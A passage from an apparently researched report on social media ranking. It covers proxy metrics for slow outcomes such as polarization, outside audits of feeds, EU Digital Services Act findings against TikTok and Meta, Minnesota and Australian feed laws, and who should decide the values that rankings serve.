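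In *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe a similar problem in medicine. The drug Tambocor suppressed irregular heartbeats, as intended, but by an estimate they cite, it caused more than 50,000 deaths.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- People with higher values of the proxy tend to have better outcomes.
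- Whatever level of the proxy we choose, the change doesn't reduce the share of people above it.
- Among people with the same value of the proxy, those who received the change do at least as well as those who didn't.

The example breaks the condition about levels, since the share of people who read more than seven articles falls from 100% to 70%. A company can check this condition with proxy data alone, as long as it looks at more than the average. The other two conditions involve the outcome under the new ranking, which the company was hoping not to wait for. Yin and colleagues offer a test for yes-or-no measures that needs outcome data only from people who had the old version, plus an estimate of how strongly the proxy affects the outcome. That effect has to exceed a certain threshold, not just be positive.

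### Sensitivity and directionality

A company that has run many experiments can also choose a proxy by its record. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, judge each candidate by two properties. Sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which the proxy changed significantly. Directionality is how closely its short-term effects followed the long-term effects on the outcome that matters, which in their case was daily active users. For *J* past experiments,

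sensitivity = (1/J) · Σⱼ 1(|tⱼ| > τ)

directionality = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √[Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)² · Σⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)²]

Here tⱼ is the proxy's effect in experiment *j* divided by its standard error, τ is the threshold for significance (about 2), and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The effects on the proxy and on daily active users are xⱼ and yⱼ, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The second formula is an ordinary correlation.

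Zito and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, calculated 70 metrics' sensitivity to changes and correlation with the long-term outcome across more than 300 experiments on a large recommender. The more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the long-term outcome. Short-term daily active users had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

They therefore looked for weighted mixtures of metrics that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other mixture is better on one property without being worse on the other. For example, the company can discard a mixture with a sensitivity of 15% and a correlation of 0.5 if another has 20% and 0.6. It would keep a mixture with 45% and 0.2 for now, because no other mixture is as sensitive. One way to find the best mixtures is to divide sensitivity into narrow bands and search for the highest correlation in each. Someone then has to choose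 among the mixtures that remain.

The chosen mixture was 8.5 times as sensitive as short-term daily active users in over 500 later experiments. When the long-term figure changed significantly, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term figure, and it never moved significantly in the opposite direction. In other analyses it did, but in fewer than 1% of experiments. These results are impressive for a one-month horizon, but "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, and after a month Facebook's users with fewer quality scores still looked more active than everyone else.

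### Noise in the record

A proxy's correlation with the slow outcome in past experiments can be mostly noise. If one group in an experiment happens to contain keener users, both the proxy and the outcome will be higher in that group, so the two can appear to move together even if no change had any effect. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando and 69 candidate proxies. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the slow outcome was real. A few experiments also dominated the estimates so heavily that the full set provided only about as much information as ten experiments.

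The usual remedy is to estimate the shared error and subtract it. Provenzano found that this made the ranking of candidate proxies worse. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time, while methods that removed all the shared error did so 64% to 73% of the time. At Zalando, metrics that rise and fall together across customers also tended to respond similarly to product changes, so the "error" contained useful information. This may well not be true of public outcomes. People who read a lot of political posts probably know more about politics, but a ranking system could increase such reading by showing posts that teach nothing.

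### Blending, and proxies that fail for some users

A company doesn't have to choose between the proxy and the outcome if it can measure both. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding experiments by a weighted average:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on outcome

The best value of *a* is higher when the proxy has followed the outcome closely in the past, and lower in large experiments, because they measure the outcome more precisely. Chou applied this method to 15 tests at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. With fewer than about 2 million people per group, clicks got all the weight. Plays got 48% of the weight at 5 million people per group and about 90% at 25 million.

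Using the proxy alone becomes riskier as experiments grow. In Chou's simulations of changes that did not improve the outcome, larger experiments led to more approvals because they could detect smaller movements in the proxy. A company could blend a survey about hostility with a faster measure in the same way, but with a few thousand survey answers, nearly all the weight would probably go to the faster measure.

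Averages can also hide failures in particular groups, as with the newcomers who read less news. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) counts how often a proxy's effect within a group goes in the opposite direction from the overall long-term result. This happened in 13% of cases in data from advertising and 68% in data from a video app, though the proxy got the overall direction right in at least 96% of tests on both datasets.

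The 68% is weak evidence. Amudala created the tests by dividing up existing datasets, so they don't cover a range of real product changes, and chance can reverse the sign in a small group. The method also compares each group with everyone's long-term result instead of its own. If a change drives away heavy users and the proxy correctly falls for them, the method still counts that as a failure.

Even checking groups wouldn't catch every harm. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes situations where a change doesn't lower the proxy for anyone, and raising the proxy doesn't harm anyone, but the change still harms some people in a way that doesn't involve the proxy.

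### Proxies for public outcomes

The slow outcome in these formulas doesn't have to be retention or revenue. A company could instead use voters' knowledge or affective polarization, and look for survey answers, toxicity scores or kinds of engagement that predict how a ranking change affects it. The main obstacle is a lack of data.

Published archives used for choosing proxies contain between 123 and 307 experiments, all with business outcomes. No comparable archive exists for social outcomes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankings and couldn't distinguish their effects on polarization, so a proxy that matched those five estimates perfectly might be matching noise. If the true effects of different rankings vary with an SD of 0.02, each experiment would need 5,000 people per group for even half of the measured variation to be real. At that size, 200 experiments would need 2 million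 respondents. Companies could use ordinary survey and usage data instead, but hostile people seek out hostile posts, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that the posts cause hostility. Free time and visits raise the same problem in a less troublesome form.

The relationship between proxy and outcome would also have to hold across different kinds of experiment and over time. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments like those it was built from, so one built from notification experiments could badly mislead a ranking team. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months. The relationship may be even less stable for political attitudes, since a proxy that predicts hostility in a quiet year could fail during an election, when people post about different things. One proxy may also predict two public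 outcomes in opposite directions. Moving hostile posts down the feed made people warmer towards the other party in one experiment, while hiding toxic posts worsened mental health in another.

Finally, once a company picks a proxy, teams start working to improve it, and Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to clicks. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but then the figure no longer predicts day-60 engagement.

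The best protection that Zito and colleagues describe is a holdout group that gets none of the changes launched based on the proxy. This would also be the cheapest place to measure a public outcome. If 100 launches each increase polarization by 0.001 SD, detecting the effect of any one of them takes nearly 16 million people per group. Their combined effect is 0.1 SD, which takes about 1,600 people per group to detect. A company could afford to survey the holdout every year, although the survey couldn't identify which launches were responsible and would miss harm that reaches both groups through what other people post.

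## Outside audits, legal duties and who chooses the values

A company that surveyed its holdout group every year would learn a lot about its effect on the public, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders who want to check a feed can use automated test accounts, their own surveys, data that users donate, or the company's internal records.

### Checking a feed from outside

Milli and colleagues used donated data, which participants collected with a browser extension, as did Epstein and colleagues. Europeans can also ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them and pass it to researchers, which may cover the phone use that an extension misses. Donated data show what real people saw but not the candidate posts that the system left out, and people who volunteer may not be typical users.

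They also don't reveal the ranking weights. Suppose a post gets 0.2 points of its score from predicted replies. The weight on replies could be 10 and the chance of a reply 2%, or the weight could be 2 and the chance 10%. The feed looks the same either way, so an auditor who sees only the order of posts can't easily tell whether the company values replies highly or expects a lot of them.

An auditor can control behaviour exactly by using test accounts. Two accounts that differ only in how long they linger on dieting videos should get similar feeds unless the system responds to lingering. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. One lingered on sad videos, and soon 93% of what it received was about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that real people have more varied interests than bots, which is a fair objection to using the 93% as an estimate of what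 users see. The test still showed how the system responded to one pattern of behaviour.

Independent surveys, such as the Neely Center's index, capture experiences that no record of posts contains, but they can't show whether the ranking caused those experiences.

Only internal records contain the results of a company's own experiments. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's ranking came from leaks and lawsuits, so it depends on what an employee happened to copy or a court happened to demand. A legal right of access would be less haphazard, but it couldn't provide data the company never recorded, such as what its users know about politics if it has never tested them.

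Burke and colleagues point out that an auditor can measure how a system serves a group without feeding the result back into the algorithm. This partly protects the measure, since Goodhart's law applies most strongly to numbers that somebody is trying to raise, but the protection weakens once a fine depends on the number.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including those from their recommender systems. The listed risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, fundamental rights, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate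 and effective" measures against these risks, which can include changing the ranking. Other articles require the companies to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and to offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling.

"Civic discourse" is close to the third meaning of public interest, which concerns democratic functions. The Act doesn't define the term or name a measure for it, so a company could test what voters know before an election or count the fake accounts it has removed. Published assessments tend towards the second approach. They generally rate each risk by likelihood and severity, then list the company's rules and tools for dealing with it. A count of removed accounts mostly measures the company's effort, though it can also rise because there are more fake accounts.

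Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, paid for by the company, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The audit checks whether the company complies with the Act, not whether its ranking serves the public. Where the Act sets no standard, the auditor has to find one. A company could pass the audit on civic discourse by having a careful process for assessing it, even if it has never measured how its feed affects voters.

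Article 40 may prove more useful. Since October 2025, researchers studying systemic risks have been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data, which could include the results of ranking experiments. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Companies can ask for changes to a request if it threatens security or trade secrets. In December 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

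### Return visits as a symptom

In 2026, the European Commission became more specific about the numbers it expects companies to examine. It preliminarily found that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

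The European Commission reached a similar view of Meta in July. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it criticised Meta's assessment of features such as infinite scroll and personalised recommendations. It said Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and should make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Neither finding is final. If the Commission confirms them, each company could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

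Companies treat retention as evidence that people value a service. The Commission treats nearly the same measure, how often people open an app, as a possible symptom of harm. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, frequent visits are consistent with either interpretation, so neither side can settle the matter with visit counts alone.

Night-time use has its own problems as an indicator. Suppose 10% of teenagers use an app compulsively, and that 60% of them are on it after midnight, compared with 20% of the others. Then 24% of all teenagers use it after midnight, but only a quarter of those are compulsive users:

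0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

A company could reasonably reply that most of its night-time users are fine, but it could still run an experiment comparing night-time use between two versions of a feed, and ask a sample of the teenagers whether they had wanted to stop. The Commission complains that the companies disregarded the indicator, and that complaint is easier to defend than a claim that the indicator alone measures compulsion.

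A third finding, in November, concerned the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in TikTok's recommender. The Commission says that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of the same (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). According to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. They also said that TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews'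 *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

### Disclosing weights, targets and experiments

In 2024, the US state of Minnesota passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of posts and to disclose the details and results of experiments on 1,000 or more users. Researchers have no public archive of experiments to help them choose proxies for social outcomes, and a law like this could begin to create one. It could also produce more material than they can review, since a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would publish about 27 a day. Most of these would measure only behaviour on the platform.

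Courts may reject some duties of this kind. Also in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought it probably forced companies to take a position on contested subjects. A duty to publish ranking weights would be less of a problem, because a weight is a plain fact about the software.

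The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre in Washington, proposed a more selective kind of disclosure in *Better Feeds* (2025). It asked platforms to publish their ranking weights and data sources, the metrics they use to judge product teams, and how they measure long-term user value, which roughly means how well a product serves what people want on reflection. It also asked them to run long-running holdouts and publish the results, checked by an independent auditor.

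The metrics used to judge teams could reveal more than the ranking weights. Weights change from month to month, and an outsider can't tell why replies have a weight of 5. But if a team is judged on time spent, its members have a reason to find whichever weights increase it. The proposed holdouts have a narrower aim, which is to measure user value, only the first of the three meanings of public interest. A holdout that measured nothing else would miss the harm a spreading rumour does to a man who has no account.

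Disclosure can also help people who want to game a ranking. Burke and colleagues say it is an open research question how to share results with the people who supply content without making manipulation easier. They add that few companies are open about whose interests their rankings serve. Spotify, an exception, states at the bottom of a page about its recommendations that commercial considerations "may influence our recommendations" in some cases.

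### Removing the metric

A government could also let people do without the metric instead of trying to improve it. On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. Under the government plan that Albanese and Wells announced in *My feed, My Way* in September, platforms have to ask new and existing users whether their default feed should show personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow.

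The plan is weaker than the move to chronological defaults that Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that choosing the second feed determines which accounts supply the posts, but not their order. A platform could presumably rank friends' posts by predicted replies and still comply. The Act also only gives the communications minister the power to require this choice, and the government was still consulting on the rules in late November.

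A true chronological feed is far easier to audit than a ranking with hundreds of terms, because anyone can check whether posts are in order of time. Nobody has to show that it measures value, either. Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that people claim to prefer such feeds but engage less when they get them. He asks whether less engagement is bad. It clearly is for a company that sells advertising, but it is less clearly bad for the user.

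Ordering by time still favours some authors over others. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, and 99 of them post once a day while one posts 50 times. That one account supplies 50 of 149 posts, or about a third of the feed. The experiments on Facebook and X found no measurable change in political attitudes when people switched to a chronological feed, and Facebook's chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

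The effect of the Australian plan will also depend on which feed people get if they ignore the question. Albanese and Wells did not say in September which feed that would be. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred the algorithmic feed to be off unless people chose it. As with Meta's setting for hiding likes, the default could matter more than the wording of the question.

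The feature the law is switching off is also surprisingly hard to define. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a "recommender feature" as the ability to select and display material using any information associated with a user's account. That information includes the list of accounts the user follows, so the definition, read literally, would include a plain chronological feed of friends' posts.

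### The company as chooser

Australia's plan leaves part of the choice to users, but someone still has to design the feeds they choose between. At present the company mostly does this. It has the data, can undo a mistake within days, and may lose users if its decisions make them unhappy. Newspaper editors also choose what goes on the front page without asking permission, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's selection of posts for its main feed can be protected speech in the same way.

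A dissatisfied newspaper reader can buy a different paper, but someone who leaves a social network can't take their friends with them. Leaving also doesn't help people who are affected by a network they never joined. One person may decide how posts are ranked, as apparently happened when Zuckerberg resisted giving reshares less weight outside civic and health posts. Burke and colleagues cite research in which people who build such systems had little freedom to consult those affected, even when they thought it would be useful.

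Competition makes this worse. A company that accepts less engagement so that its users are better informed risks losing them to a rival that doesn't. Its managers may therefore be unable to adopt a different ranking even if they sincerely want one.

### The regulator and the charge of paternalism

A regulator can require every competitor to change at once, and it can act for people who don't use the service. In a democracy, voters can also replace the government that wrote the rules. For example, ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal the online safety law if his party wins in 2028.

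Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and penalties of up to 5% of global revenue would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. These criticisms have some merit. Under the September draft, the minister could add new kinds of "seriously harmful" material if satisfied that they might cause serious harm. The minister would have to seek and consider advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the independent regulator, first, but would not have to follow it. A company facing a fine that large would probably demote a doubtful post rather than defend it.

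The objection is weaker against duties to measure. The Australian draft requires companies to assess their risks in writing every year, and before changes that could introduce new ones. They must record how well they expect each remedy to work, and why. The Commissioner may also set "standards, benchmarks or other metrics" for the assessment, a power that could fill the gap in the European Act. None of this requires a platform to promote particular opinions. Still, whoever writes the benchmark has some influence. For example, a government could choose questions that suit it for a test of political knowledge.

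The draft has a different limitation. Companies must give their assessments to the Commissioner on request, but they don't have to publish them. The duty also focuses on harms to individuals. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought it very unlikely that the duty would in practice cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom. Governments may find it safer to regulate teenagers' sleep than the quality of political debate, and some of their reasons are good.

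Vague rules also cause trouble for regulators. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the Commission's case against Meta is legally weak. Under European law, authorities may punish someone only for breaking a rule clear enough to follow. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or optimising for engagement, and a company could hardly have inferred from them that it must turn autoplay off by default. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks after public consultation, as it has for the protection of minors under another article, but it had not done so here.

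Morgan thinks the finding makes more sense as the start of a negotiation. The Commission's decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, so a binding decision on Meta might not come until late 2027, and years of appeals would follow. In the meantime, Meta could offer to redesign its apps. That might help users sooner, but the two sides would settle the details largely in private. Morgan agrees that compulsive use is a serious harm and wants the Commission to write guidelines with outside groups before it enforces them.

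Regulators also face the charge of paternalism, or overruling people's choices for their own good. The hardest case, which Stray and colleagues raise, involves dieting videos and eating disorders. The Commission's finding about TikTok's weight-loss videos has made it a practical question.

But the charge applies in full only when a platform overrules what people want even on reflection, and only to protect them from themselves. If someone keeps watching certain videos but says they want to stop, a platform that shows fewer of them is choosing between two of the person's own wishes, not replacing them with the regulator's. If a rumour harms the person it is about, a platform that demotes it is protecting someone other than the reader. Overruling adults' considered wishes for their own protection needs a strong justification, such as good evidence of serious harm. Most people accept it more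 readily for children.

### Each user as chooser

Letting users decide avoids much of this. People who disagree about what a good feed is can each have their own, and the state doesn't have to take sides. The Australian government presented its plan as a way of "giving people control". The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, wants to go further than letting users turn ranking off. It argues that chronological order shouldn't be the end point, and it wants to encourage open networks that separate the social network from the software that ranks its posts. Bluesky users can already stop using a ranking and stay connected to their friends.

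In practice, few people use the controls that exist, and those who do can misjudge whether they work. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which fake controls made users more satisfied, and others in which people didn't notice large effects of real ones. A company that judged its controls by how much control users felt they had could therefore keep useless ones and remove ones that work. An independent test would change a setting and measure whether the feed changed.

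Individual choice also leaves out harm to others. People who pick an angrier feed get what they want, but the targets of their anger have no say. Even users who would like everyone to be better informed have little reason to choose a duller feed, because one more informed voter hardly affects an election. These problems mean that somebody has to limit which feeds people can choose, but they don't justify taking the choice away.

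### A representative body

A body that represents everyone affected could set those limits and decide how to trade one group's interests against another's. Facebook once tried something like this. In 2012, it asked users to vote on changes to its policies, including one that would end such votes. About 669,000 people voted, roughly 88% of them against the changes. But the result was binding only if 30% of users, or around 300 million people, took part, and the company went ahead with the changes.

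A random sample would have been cheaper and more informative. The 669,000 were less than 0.1% of users, and probably the most annoyed. With 1,000 people chosen at random, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points, however many users the platform has. The sample can also hear evidence before it decides. In 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries for online discussions about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. This showed that deliberation is possible on a large scale, though it didn't deal with how to rank a feed, and Meta chose the topic and kept the final decision.

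Smaller consultations are common but less representative. Stray and colleagues drew up their list of values using a survey and workshop of about 40 people from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and charities. These people know a lot about recommenders, but nobody elected them. Stray and colleagues describe their work as a way to find relevant values, not universal ones.

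A random sample of the public can't set hundreds of weights, but it may not need to. Suppose experiments on two rankings, A and B, give the following made-up effects in standard deviations.

| Ranking | User satisfaction | Knowledge of local politics |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| B | −0.01 | +0.03 |

If one SD of knowledge is worth *k* times as much as one SD of satisfaction, the total value of A is 0.02 − 0.01*k* and that of B is −0.01 + 0.03*k*. They are equal when *k* = 0.75. The members therefore only have to decide whether knowledge matters at least three-quarters as much as satisfaction, and they may agree on that even if they disagree a good deal about the exact weight.

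This depends on experiments precise enough to fill in the table, and they are expensive. Recruiting, paying and briefing the sample's members also costs money, and a global platform would need to decide whether a panel in Australia may set the ranking for Indonesia. The organisers choose the experts and frame the options, so a company or government could steer the result without breaking any rule. Unless a law makes the decision binding, the company can ignore it, as Facebook did in 2012.
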